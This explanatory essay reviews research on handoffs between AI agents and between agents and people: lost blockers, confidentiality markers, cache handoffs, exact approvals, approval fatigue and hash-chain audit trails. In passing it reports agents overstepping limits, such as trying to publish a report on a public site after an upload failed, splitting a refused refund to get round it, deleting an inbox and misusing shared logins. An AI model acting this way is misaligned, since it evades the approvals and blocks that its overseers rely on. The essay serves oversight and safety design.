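Users often switch models partway through a task. They may switch to a stronger model when a cheap one struggles, or to a cheap one once the hard part is over. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) tested both directions on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with two pairs of models: Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. The switch came at one of seven points in the first half of a typical run, and the edited files always carried over.

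They measured how much of the quality gap between the two models a handoff recovers. If R is the share of tasks solved,

gap recovered = (R_handoff − R_weak) / (R_strong − R_weak).

The result is 0% if the handoff does no better than the weak model alone and 100% if it matches the strong one. The table gives averages over the seven switch points, with the mean cost per task in brackets.

| Passed on with the files | Haiku to Opus | Luna to Sol | Opus to Haiku | Sol to Luna |
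|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full transcript** | 47% ($1.61) | 36% ($0.36) | 50% ($0.51) | 79% ($0.41) |
| **Sender's summary** | 60% ($0.75) | 40% ($0.27) | 56% ($0.52) | 72% ($0.43) |
| **Receiver's summary** | 49% ($0.98) | 40% ($0.43) | 42% ($0.53) | 75% ($0.42) |
| **No transcript** | 64% ($0.81) | 84% ($0.50) | 28% ($0.59) | 53% ($0.43) |

When Haiku, the weaker model, handed over to Opus, dropping the transcript gave the best results, and Haiku's account of the problem seems to have held Opus back. Dropping the transcript gave the worst results when Opus handed over to Haiku. Haiku could use Opus's account, and without it needed 1.6 times as many steps as with a summary.

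For the Claude models, passing on the full transcript was worse than starting over. If the user stopped Haiku at the switch point, deleted its files and started Opus from the beginning, Opus solved 79.2% of the tasks, and the total cost was $0.90, including Haiku's wasted work. With Haiku's transcript, the success rate was 69.2% and the cost was $1.61. Removing the transcript but keeping the files raised the success rate only to 72.4%. So a struggling agent's files can also make the next agent less successful, and sometimes it is best to pass on only the original task.

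Ganz and colleagues attribute the extra cost to the transcript's length, which made each of Opus's steps 2.2 times as expensive as with the sender's summary. They suggest that quality fell because the weaker model's wrong turns may anchor the stronger one. But the full transcript also came with no message that the model had changed, so Opus received Haiku's reasoning as if it were its own. In the other conditions, the harness added a message saying that a previous agent had done the work. Labeling the transcript might have recovered some of the lost quality, but nobody tested this.

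These results fit better with those of KC and Budathoki than they seem to. Qwen solved at least as many tasks from the files alone as the models that took over from it, and Devstral, the weakest of those models by this measure, gained the most from the trace. Both studies are consistent with the idea that a transcript helps when the model that wrote it is at least as capable as the model reading it.

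The pattern depends on the task, however. In coding, the receiver has the task description and can reread the files. Ganz and colleagues also tried conversations in which the user reveals the requirements gradually. In those, handing the full transcript from the weaker Claude model to the stronger one recovered 86% of the gap, while the reverse handoff recovered only 31%. Only the model that works last sees the complete request, so it helps if that is the stronger one. In web research with the GPT models, the full transcript recovered 95.8% of the gap when the stronger model took over, but restarting that model from scratch was cheaper.

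They didn't test summaries or missing transcripts on these tasks. But the returns case resembles the conversations more than the coding. Only the transcript shows that the customer accepted a refund, so an agent that received only the order files couldn't learn of it.

### How a requirement becomes a remark

The measures so far count finished tasks, but an agent can finish a task and still break a rule on the way. A handoff can cause this without leaving anything out. Suppose the returns agent writes to the refund agent: "Customer has accepted $240 for the coat and is keen to get it today. Manager sign-off is in progress, should be a formality." The message still mentions the approval, but it no longer tells the refund agent to wait for it.

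Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied this sort of change. They describe a blocker with four fields,

z = (s, q, o, f),

where s is the stop status, q the prerequisite, o the owner who can resolve it, and f the fallback, meaning what the agent may do instead. For the refund, s forbids paying now, q is approval of $240, o is the manager, and f is to wait and tell the customer that the shop is reviewing her refund.

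In each test, a reviewer with full information identified the blocker, a model wrote a handoff, and an executor chose an action using the handoff but not the original policy. The reviewer found the blocker in all 1,296 episodes of the main experiment, which covered six model configurations, so any later loss came from the handoff. A blocker counts as *deactivated* if the handoff omits it or weakens it, for example to a caveat.

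| What happened in the handoff | Blocker deactivated | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| **Copied unchanged** | 0% | 0% |
| **Compressed, with its fields kept** | 27.8% | 0% |
| **Replaced by a similar past case** | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| **Absorbed into an existing plan** | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| **Repeatedly described as low risk** | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| **Check left to the next agent** | 76.7% | 60.8% |
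| **Compressed repeatedly** | 97.2% | 31.9% |

Leaving the check to the next agent was the most dangerous choice. "Please make sure approvals are in order" gives the refund agent a vague duty without naming a manager or instructing it to stop.

Sun and colleagues then repaired 64 damaged handoffs by inserting the correct values of all four fields, and ran each through two executors. The executors recognised the blocker in 99.2% of runs, up from 6.2%, and forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 0.0%.

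The stop status mattered most. When the other three fields were restored but the stop status was left out, the executors chose the forbidden action in 7.0% of runs. Leaving out any other single field caused no forbidden actions. In a separate test that restored one field at a time, the stop status alone reduced forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while the prerequisite alone reduced them only to 73.4%. So "approval is missing" is a weaker instruction than "do not send the refund". The other fields are still useful because an agent that knows only that it must stop can't tell what would let it continue or whom to ask.

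The setup probably exaggerates how often this leads to harm. In the harness, the executor had instructions to treat the handoff as authoritative, to use a fallback if the handoff stated an explicit blocker, and not to let caveats stop it. Once the requirement had become a caveat in the handoff, an executor that went ahead was following its instructions. The executor also chose from a short list of actions in an invented business setting, with no tool that might reject the call.

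The deactivation rates depend on the model and the prompt, but not on the executor. Across all conditions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro deactivated the blocker in 65% to 70% of episodes and GPT-5.4-mini in 22.7%. In a smaller check with other models, GPT-5.4 with its thinking mode off did so in 2.9%. The 97.2% comes from 72 episodes in which a single model response simulated the whole chain of summaries, and the framing and format changed along with the number of summaries. A single light summary, tested separately, deactivated 25% of blockers and led to no forbidden actions.

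### Why a correct action can hide a damaged handoff

Repeated compression damaged nearly every handoff, but the executor chose a forbidden action in under a third of those episodes. A test that checked only the final action would have missed the damage in the rest.

Sun and colleagues show this most clearly with the same 64 damaged handoffs. They left the handoffs unrepaired but told the executor to check whether the handoff showed an authorisation before acting. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, even though 95.3% of the handoffs still had a deactivated blocker.

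That may be good enough for one refund. If the refund agent checks for an approval, finds none and asks the manager, the customer gets the right amount. But other agents may use the same handoff. An agent that prepares the accounts in the evening has no reason to check for an approval, because it isn't about to pay anyone. It could read that sign-off was a formality and list the $240 as approved.

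To know whether its handoffs work, a team therefore has to test the record as well as the outcome. One way is to compare the blockers that were open before the handoff with those in the record. A program can do this if both are in named fields, but comparing free text takes a person or another model.

### Five formats compared

The lost rules in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* restrict actions. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied rules about who may learn something, such as "for the scheduler only" or "don't put this in the report". They wrote 36 short scenarios containing 72 such rules and had models write handoffs in five formats. A judge model scored each rule 1 if it was preserved, 0.75 if paraphrased, 0.35 if weakened and 0 if absent.

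| Format | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| **Free text** | 0.976 | 0.781 |
| **Free text with a length limit** | 0.916 | 0.885 |
| **Free text, told to keep the markers** | 0.959 | 0.949 |
| **Template with separate sections** | 0.984 | 0.949 |
| **Typed schema** | 0.938 | 0.834 |

The typed schema, with a field reserved for markers, came fourth with both models. A simple template that separated operational facts from local context did best or tied for best. Each score is based on only 36 handoffs, so the order could easily change, but the results give no evidence that a stricter format makes a model more careful about what it writes.

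The scores are high partly because the task was easy. The source conversations averaged 29 words, so a model could copy nearly everything. With a 25-word limit, marker survival fell to 0.690 for GPT-5-mini and 0.580 for DeepSeek, while survival of the operational facts stayed at 0.97 or above. The models had to cut only a little, and they mostly cut the rules. On 493 examples written by other researchers, marker survival under compression fell to 0.28.

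Wang and colleagues also tested what the next agent did with a marker that survived. They gave it a sensitive fact with a marker of varying strength and counted how many of 48 outputs disclosed the fact:

| Marker | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 44 | 38 |
| **"Use discretion"** | 35 | 24 |
| **"Please consider not disclosing"** | 6 | 5 |
| **States that the fact is confidential** | 2 | 2 |

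These counts cover only exact phrases and known variants. A model that also checked for paraphrases found more leaks, but the same large drop between the second and third rows. A polite request worked far better than a vague appeal to judgement, presumably because the request specified the action to avoid.

A typed field did prevent leaks when its contents were correct. The researchers attached a list of permitted audiences to each fact, and neither model leaked anything in 48 outputs. When they reversed the lists, the models leaked in 44 and 38 outputs. With 30% of the audience labels wrong, the models leaked in 11 and 15 outputs.

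The schema that came fourth and the lists that stopped every leak are both typed formats, but a model filled in the schema, while the researchers filled in the lists from the correct answers. So fixed fields are most useful where a program can fill them from a reliable source, such as the shop's policy file or its event log. Where a model has to fill them by interpreting a conversation, it may still fail to recognise a rule, even with a field to put it in.

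Passing the whole conversation isn't a safe alternative for this kind of rule. A single agent given all of it, including explicit markers, still leaked in 20 of 48 outputs with GPT-5-mini and 11 with DeepSeek. Chen's agents never broke a rule that was in their full transcript, but Chen's tests used newer models and checked for one forbidden tool call, which is probably easier to avoid than a sentence that reveals too much.

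The loss can also be harder to notice in longer chains of agents. When three agents worked in turn and each recalled only part of the previous one's record, marker survival fell by 0.38 with GPT-5-mini and 0.28 with DeepSeek between the first handoff and the third. Leaks sometimes became rarer at the later steps because the sensitive fact had disappeared along with its marker.

### Passing internal activations

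Agents can exchange a model's internal data instead of text. As a model reads, each of its attention layers computes two lists of numbers for each token, called a key and a value, which the model stores in a *KV cache* to avoid recomputing them. *Beyond tokens* (2026) distinguishes this cache from other internal data that agents could exchange, such as *hidden states*, the outputs of whole layers.

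In an ordinary handoff, the sender turns its internal state into words and the receiver processes those words from the beginning. In a *latent handoff*, the harness gives the receiver the sender's cache. *Agent Primitives* (2026) describes a simple version. At each layer, the harness joins two caches,

combined cache = [receiver's instructions, sender's cache],

and renumbers the positions so that they form one sequence. The receiver then generates its reply as though it had already read everything the sender had. This works because a model's next token depends on the stored keys and values, not on the original text. Both agents have to use the same model, or the numbers won't mean the same thing to the receiver.

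Passing a model's cache instead of text can improve speed and, in some tests, accuracy. *KVMARK* (2026) cites consistent gains over text in mathematical reasoning, common-sense questions and programming, without extra training. In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) trained a small adapter that translates one model's cache for another, so the models needn't be identical. In early experiments where the two models had read different material, communication was 8.5 times as fast as with text, and exact-match accuracy improved by 23%.

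A cache holds data for every token at every layer, so there can be a lot to transfer. The system in *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) reduces the amount by sending data from a single layer.

The drawback is serious for a task with permissions. No ordinary program can look in a cache for the missing approval, and an engineer can't compare the blockers before and after the handoff. The harness could log the text the sender had read, but some systems also pass on reasoning that the model did in its internal numbers and never wrote out as text. If the refund agent paid too early, nobody could tell from the handoff whether it had ignored the blocker or never received it. A cache can also change in transit without anyone noticing, and *KVMARK* proposes a watermark to detect this.

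Two agents working on the same mathematics problem may not need a readable handoff, since someone can check the answer. The shop could also send both a cache for speed and a short written record of the blockers. Programs would then check the record rather than the cache.

### Three working designs

*MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes a system for engineering simulations in which agents pass each other only documents with a fixed structure, not their message histories. One agent works out the problem with an engineer and writes a specification. A second turns the specification into a plan, and a third carries out the plan in simulation software.

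The plan consists of steps, and every step has three parts:

- **Objective:** what the step should achieve.
- **Approach:** the operations to perform and the values they need.
- **Verification:** how to check that the step worked.

The third agent never receives the original specification, so each step has to contain everything that agent needs. This keeps the handoff short, but a requirement that the planner leaves out is lost unless somebody notices. The engineer approves both documents and so has two chances to catch the omission. The harness then rebuilds the third agent's input from the current step and an inventory of the model built so far.

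MarkovSim passed 16 of 18 runs on six standard problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the work, and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, played the engineer. The result is for the whole system, so it isn't clear how much the handoffs contributed.

*MechMath Agent Team* (Cao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes MechMath, a system for mathematical research in which a central agent, the orchestrator, assigns work to subagents. The orchestrator keeps a ledger of each task's identifier, description, owner and status. Only the orchestrator may change the ledger, and only under fixed rules, so a subagent can't mark its own proof as finished. Subagents write in separate folders and exchange structured files instead of conversations. The orchestrator doesn't read these files, and it passes the next subagent only the one it needs, such as a single proposition to verify.

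Cao and colleagues report that the system solved 11 problems in two months of use, with mathematicians able to step in. This result doesn't isolate the effect of the handoffs either. The ledger shows clearly who is responsible for what, but none of its four fields is for prerequisites or fallbacks, so those have to be in the files.

Agents from different companies can't rely on a shared ledger. Agent2Agent, an open protocol that Google introduced in 2025, gives them a common way to send each other tasks and report progress. In version 0.3 of its specification, a task's status can be *submitted*, *working*, *input-required*, *auth-required*, *completed*, *failed*, *canceled*, *rejected* or *unknown*. The first agent can tell from the status alone whether a task has failed or is waiting for information. For the refund, *input-required* would show that the work is on hold, but the accompanying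 message would have to specify that the missing input is a manager's approval of $240 and that the agent must not pay in the meantime.

### The returns handoff, filled in

A record for order 5512 can combine these designs. The harness writes most of it from the event log, including the whole blocker, and the model adds only the two entries that need interpretation. The refund agent receives this at 10:15:

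```
return:        ret_k4x9, order 5512
from, to:      returns agent -> refund agent
written:       10:15, from events 1-4 of the log

task:          refund line 1 (coat), $240;
               then email the customer
finished when: payment system lists one refund of $240
               and the email has gone out

BLOCKER
  status:      STOP. Do not call issue_refund.
  needs:       approval of $240 for ret_k4x9
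  owner:       manager; asked 10:14, no answer yet
  meanwhile:   wait; may tell the customer that her
               refund is under review

done:          order lookup 10:08; stock check 10:09;
               approval request sent 10:14
not done:      refund; confirmation email
fact:          larger coat, 0 in stock at 10:09
               (stock server, live count)
refund key:    refund-5512-line1

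audience:      the $200 approval limit is for staff and
               the shop's agents; do not tell customers

ADDED BY THE MODEL
  decision:    refund, not exchange or store credit;
               larger size out of stock, customer agreed
  reading:     "it" in her 10:12 message means the coat only

full log:      available on request, events 1-4
```

The blocker has all four fields, and the first names the forbidden call. The audience line states what not to disclose and to whom, because "use discretion" would give little guidance. The decision entry covers the kind of choice that Yan worries about. The interpretation of "it" cites its source message, so the refund agent can look that message up before paying.

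Before the handoff, the harness checks that the record lists every blocker still open in the log, with no empty fields. When the manager's approval arrives at 11:02, the harness removes the blocker and sends the refund agent a new version of the record. Neither model can remove the blocker, and the refund tool still checks for the approval independently in case the refund agent overlooks the record.

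## What should pass between an agent and a human?

A person who approves an agent's action needs to see what the action will do, and the approval should count only for that action in those circumstances. When a person takes over a task, or hands it back to the agent, the receiver needs to know what has changed and what is still in progress. According to the evidence, human reviewers approve nearly every request and miss many errors that produce no warning. In one controlled study, a better display made them more confident but barely more accurate. Programs should therefore do as much of the checking as they can, so that people get fewer requests.

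### When the agent asks for approval

Suppose the returns agent's 10:14 email to the manager said only "OK to refund order 5512?" The manager might say yes with only the coat in mind, and an agent that had misread the customer would then refund the boots too. To decide, the manager needs to know which item the refund is for, how much it cost, why the customer wants her money back, why the agent is asking, and whether the shop could reverse the payment.

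Coding agents often give people less information than this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it doesn't show what the script does. The shop's manager would learn even less from `issue_refund(ret_k4x9)`.

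*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, proposes as a hypothesis for others to test that a preview of an action's effects would lead to closer review and better decisions, not only more confidence.

A refusal also has to make clear whether the objection is to the method or the goal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes a user who refused several requests, then watched the agent try another approach and couldn't tell whether it still respected the boundary. An agent told only "no" to a $240 refund might reasonably try two refunds of $120.

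Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, observed twelve people using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. When the agent asked for approval, four of them wanted to propose an alternative instead of only accepting or rejecting. With that option, the manager could answer "no refund, offer store credit", which tells the agent what to do instead.

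### An approval for one action

The manager's approval at 11:02 could take this form:

```
action:     issue_refund
arguments:  ret_k4x9, line 1 (coat), $240
based on:   customer returns line 1 only
approver:   manager, from the manager's own login
given:      11:02
expires:    18:00 today
uses:       one
```

The harness allows the refund only if

call = approved call, facts now = facts then, time < expiry, and the approval is unused.

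Now suppose the customer writes at 11:03, before the refund goes out, that she would like to return the boots as well. If the agent requests $335, the amount doesn't match the approval and the harness rejects the call. But the agent could instead send two refunds. The $240 for the coat matches the approval, and the $95 for the boots is below the limit, so it needs no approval. The customer would get $335, although the manager had agreed to $240 on the understanding that she was keeping the boots.

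The `based on` field prevents this. The customer's message changes the list of items she is returning, so the old approval lapses. The harness restores the blocker and sends the manager a new request for the full $335.

This field should contain only the facts the manager relied on. If it covered the whole state, a "thank you" from the customer would cancel the approval. Someone has to choose those facts in advance, and the harness won't detect changes to any they leave out.

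The harness has to make these checks when it runs the call, because the facts can change after the approval arrives. Each approval should work only once, because several processes can resume from the same one, as they did in Khan's tests of LangGraph. Checking the approver's login guards against a customer who tells the agent that the manager has already agreed.

For `setup.py`, the record would also need a hash of the script. Otherwise the agent could edit the file after the user approved running it.

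Many users grant much looser permissions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking for approval. Many of these rules cover every Python or Node program, which in practice allows the agent to do almost anything.

The case for exact approvals rests on design reasoning. The closest evidence comes from the gates that Reddy and colleagues tested, which also compared a call with stored records before allowing it.

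### Storing the run while it waits

The manager took 48 minutes to answer. The harness can save the event log, the pending tool call with its arguments, the question and the name of the person who may answer, and then stop, so no process has to run during the wait. When the answer arrives, the harness adds it to the log, recomputes the state, checks the approval and runs the tool call before calling the model again.

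OpenHands stores the paused state in its own records, while the Model Context Protocol puts it in the message that the application sends back. With either method, the saved state can be out of date by the time someone answers. If a user is asked to approve deleting three files and saves new work in one of them before answering, "yes" no longer refers to the same contents. The server should compare the files with the versions that existed when it requested approval.

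Developers also have to know which steps run again after a pause. In LlamaIndex Workflows, for example, a workflow that emails the manager and then waits could send the email twice.

### When the agent can't finish

Suppose the shop has refunded the coat and the courier then loses it on the way back. The agent has no rule for this, so it *escalates* the case, which means passing it to a person with more authority or knowledge. The person could receive this:

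```
question:   who bears the loss: courier, customer or shop?
why you:    no rule covers returns lost in the post
done:       refund of $240, confirmed 11:04 Monday
tried:      courier tracking; last scan Tuesday 08:10
in doubt:   claim sent to courier Friday 15:24, timed out
until then: do not charge the customer
```

If a handoff doesn't include the question the person needs to answer, they have to read the whole case to find out why they have it. They also need a list of what the agent has tried, or they will repeat it. The agent is most likely to leave out an attempt whose outcome it doesn't know, because it has no result to report. For example, if the list omits a claim that the agent may have filed with the courier, the person may file a second one.

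The agent also needs a rule for when to stop trying. Cognition found that its smaller model was bad at judging when to ask for help, so leaving this decision to the model seems risky. Claude Code counts blocked tool calls instead. In its *auto mode*, a separate classifier model screens tool calls and blocks risky ones, and the agent usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user for approval.

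An agent can cause harm by looking for a workaround when an action fails. Anthropic describes an agent that couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A classifier blocked the attempt, and the harness prompted the user to decide what to do.

### When a person interrupts

A person may also stop an agent that hasn't asked for anything, as Summer Yue did when OpenClaw was deleting her inbox. That person needs to know which actions have already taken effect and which are still in progress. If the manager presses stop a second after the harness has sent the refund, the refund still goes through, so a screen that shows "stopped" would be misleading.

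The agent needs a record of whether the person stopped one call, one approach or the whole task. If the harness records only that the run ended, the next run may follow the old plan. The harness should log the interruption as a blocker that only the blocker's owner can remove, which also protects the record from compaction.

The person who interrupts an agent often hasn't been watching it. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, eight of the twelve participants wanted to leave the agent running and come back later. Nine found its text, plans or screenshots too long or repetitive. One said that after missing a point, "it's hard for me to go back". Three wanted the agent to show what had changed in a revised plan, which would be much shorter than the full trace.

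### When the agent gets the task back

Suppose the manager takes over order 5512 before the refund goes out. The manager phones the payment company, has it refund the coat, promises the customer free delivery on her next order, and then tells the agent to continue. The agent's log still lists the refund as pending. The idempotency key won't prevent a second refund, because the refund made by phone doesn't carry that key.

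Before the agent resumes, the harness should read the refunds, the order and the messages sent since the manager took over, and add every change to the log. This would reveal the refund but not the promise of free delivery, which only the manager and the customer know about. The manager has to write down the promise, along with what the agent should do next.

"Continue" isn't enough of an instruction, as the deleted emails in Wang and colleagues' inbox tests showed.

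People may also want to go back to the step with an error, correct it and let the agent continue from there, as did four participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study. A harness with an event log can copy the run up to that step, but copying doesn't undo any refunds issued or emails sent in later steps. The agent needs a list of these actions, or it will plan as though they hadn't happened.

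### How carefully do people read requests?

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore commissioned a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a special environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one.

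Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command, whereas auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The share of dangerous commands that testers refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this decline in attention *approval fatigue*.

Anthropic published these figures to justify a default in its own product. The testers also weren't risking their own code, which probably made them less careful than developers at work. The drop within sessions might partly reflect differences between the testers who got through 50 prompts and those who didn't. But even if working developers caught dangerous commands three times as often, they would still approve more than half of them.

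Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Plans appear less often than permission prompts and concern something the user has an opinion about. But a user may reject a plan only because they prefer a different design, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how well people spot dangerous steps.

### How well do people find errors?

In their first study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people to use Magentic-UI to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent failed to find the youth price and estimated it, and only half of those participants noticed. On another task, a participant believed a log entry that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, although the cart held two.

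In a second study, twelve people judged an agent's finished tasks using three kinds of summary. They recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the ranking is tentative. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, which may be why the flowchart did worst.

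The third study tested a new interface that showed requirements and assumptions, with links to the relevant steps and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with a version of the existing trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Existing trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct judgements** | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| **Average time** | 233 s | 221 s |
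| **Confidence, all answers (1–7)** | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| **Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7)** | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The difference in accuracy is two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the new one didn't help them catch more errors. It also made them surer of the wrong answers they accepted. Participants could use a browser, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the new interface's benefit.

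*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found a similar pattern in programming. Thirty-six people worked with an agent that produced correct results, visible failures or silent defects. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced evidence that would have revealed the defect, and some misread the evidence they had.

A reviewer therefore needs a specific claim that could turn out to be wrong. The manager can check "Agent took 'it' to mean the coat only" against one sentence from the customer, but has nothing to compare with "The customer's request has been processed correctly."

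### Structured handoffs in hospitals

The best evidence that structured handoffs reduce harm comes from hospitals, where doctors hand over their patients at the end of a shift. I-PASS is a program for these handoffs, named after its five parts: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situational awareness with contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiving doctor, who restates what they have understood.

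*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) compared nine hospitals before and after they adopted I-PASS, covering 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable adverse events fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3. Non-preventable adverse events hardly changed, so a general improvement in care is a less likely explanation. But the study had no control group, and errors fell significantly at only six of the nine sites.

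*Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023) reports what happened when the program was extended to 32 hospitals. The share of written handoffs with all five elements rose from 10% to 74%. Doctors reported 47% less harm from bad handoffs, but they knew about the program. Several of the researchers hold shares in a company that sells I-PASS training, although they designed the study before the company existed and had independent statisticians analyse the data.

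Other results are weaker. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) found better handoffs for 18 months but no significant change in clinical outcomes. In a randomised trial, six children's intensive care units in Argentina adopted I-PASS at different times. Their handoffs improved, but the rate of preventable adverse events was 60.4 per 1,000 days in hospital both with and without the program, though the confidence interval includes a reduction of about a quarter. A review for AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research, concludes from evidence mainly in teaching hospitals that I-PASS "probably improves" patients' outcomes.

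Only part of this carries over to agents. I-PASS combines its format with workshops, observation and feedback, so nobody knows how much the format contributes. Both parties to the handoff are also trained doctors who can question each other. A harness can fill in required fields every time without training, but the Argentine trial suggests that complete handoffs don't guarantee less harm.

The receiver's synthesis may be the most useful part to copy. When the manager returns a case, the agent could reply "You have refunded the coat and promised free delivery. I will email her to confirm both" and wait for a correction. The manager would notice a misunderstanding before the customer did. It is not yet known whether this works as well with a model as with a doctor.

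### Does more structure mean more routine approval?

Each added field gives people more to read, and a form that looks the same every time encourages skimming. Keebler, Lazzara and Patzer (2016), in *Meta-analyses of the effects of standardized handoff protocols*, found that structured handoffs generally helped, but cautioned that they can take longer and still leave things out. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks in their interface contributed to false confidence. Exact approvals also create more requests, because the manager must answer again whenever a relevant fact changes.

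The manager doesn't have to read the whole record, though. The harness can check the fields and show only what requires a decision:

```
Refund $335 on order 5512?
You approved $240 for the coat at 11:02. She now also
wants to return the boots ($95). Nothing paid yet.
[Approve $335]  [Coat only]  [Something else]
```

This is shorter than most emails and shows what changed. It also offers an answer other than yes or no.

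Reducing the number of approval requests probably matters more than shortening them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares several ways to do this. A *sandbox*, which limits the damage an agent can do, cut Claude Code's requests by 84%, according to Anthropic, but someone has to configure it correctly. Users can also approve a plan instead of each step, or permanently allow a type of action, including its dangerous uses. The paper found that only screening actions by risk seemed likely to combine few requests with good security. It also found that no product did this, though Claude Code's auto mode appears to.

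Automatic screening makes mistakes too. Auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's own test, and the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

The shop's simplest control is the limit. At $200, the manager might see a few requests a day and have time to look at each customer's message. At $20, nearly every return would need approval, and by the fiftieth the manager would probably be approving requests without reading them.

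## What must a record contain to serve as an audit trail?

An audit trail must let an outsider establish what an agent did, and on whose authority, without relying on the operator's word. Each record should identify the agent, the person it acted for, the permission it used, the input it had, the action, the result, and the versions of the model and its configuration. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators had to piece much of this information together from partial logs. A hash chain can expose later changes to audit records if an outsider keeps a copy of the latest hash, but it can't expose an action that nobody recorded.

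### A reader who may not trust the operator

An engineer who debugs a failed run usually works for the company that ran it. She can query the database, ask colleagues what they changed, and run the agent again. She has little reason to suspect that somebody has edited the log.

An auditor comes from outside, often months later, and may suspect exactly that. The auditor also asks about runs that worked. If the $240 refund for order 5512 passed every check and went through, an engineer has nothing to investigate, but the shop's accountant can still ask who allowed an agent to pay it.

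Suppose the accountant finds the refund on a bank statement six weeks later. Each question she might ask calls for a field in the record:

| Question | Field | For order 5512 |
|---|---|---|
| **Which agent did this?** | acting agent | refund agent, under its own login |
| **For whom?** | person it acted for | the customer, through the returns desk |
| **Who allowed it?** | permission used | manager's approval at 11:02: coat, $240, one use |
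| **What did it have to go on?** | input seen | the full text sent to the model before the call |
| **What did it do?** | action | `issue_refund(ret_k4x9)` at 11:04 |
| **What came of it?** | result | $240 paid, with the payment system's reference |
| **Under what setup?** | versions | model, instructions, refund tool, approval rules |

The first field is only useful if each agent has its own login. If all the shop's agents share one, the payment company can confirm that the shop issued the refund, but only the shop's log identifies the agent. OpenAI had let many of its research agents share one login to an internal software repository. It removed that login from new work in early July 2026, after agents misused the repository.

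The permission field should point to the approval, because the agent that gives an instruction may not have the authority to approve it. The returns agent asked the refund agent to pay, but it had no power to approve $240. If the record contained only "requested by returns agent", a reader couldn't tell whether anyone with that power had approved the payment.

The versions should show which rules applied on the day, such as the $200 limit, and which safeguards were active. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, has proposed questions for outside investigators of AI incidents. According to The Decoder, these include which models were involved, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active.

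The trail should include refusals too. If the agent first requested $335 and the harness rejected it, the accountant would want to know.

### A chain of three records

The shop holds the log, so it could edit the log before the accountant arrives. A *hash chain* makes edits detectable. A function H gives each record a hash that also covers the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i).

Here are three records from the returns case. The hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones, and the chain starts from h(0) = 0000.

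| i | Record i | Computation | h(i) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 10:14 agent asks manager to approve $240 | H(0000, record 1) | 7c1e |
| **2** | 11:02 manager approves $240 | H(7c1e, record 2) | b40a |
| **3** | 11:04 payment system confirms refund of $240 | H(b40a, record 3) | 19f3 |

Suppose a forger later changes record 2 so that the manager appears to have approved $335. The accountant recomputes its hash and gets e85d, which doesn't match the stored b40a. If the forger also replaces b40a with e85d, record 3 fails the same check, because its stored hash was computed from b40a. To hide the edit, the forger has to recompute every hash from record 2 to the end.

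The shop can do that in a fraction of a second. The rebuilt chain might end in 62c7 instead of 19f3, but every link in it is correct, so an accountant who has never seen the original can't tell that it was changed.

A missing record is no easier to find. If the harness never logged the refund, the chain ends at b40a and passes every check.

### What a witness adds

A *witness* is a party outside the operator's control that regularly stores two values, the number of records and the latest hash. Suppose the accountant's firm stored "3, 19f3" at noon. If the shop rebuilds the chain that evening, the third hash will no longer match the stored one, and if it deletes record 3, the count will be too low. The witness doesn't need to see any customer data.

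Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes an open-source package that works this way. The package writes one line for each tool call, model call, data access or approval, and anyone with the file can check the chain. Its developer, Brian Kuan, says most adopters so far are engineers and security researchers trying it out.

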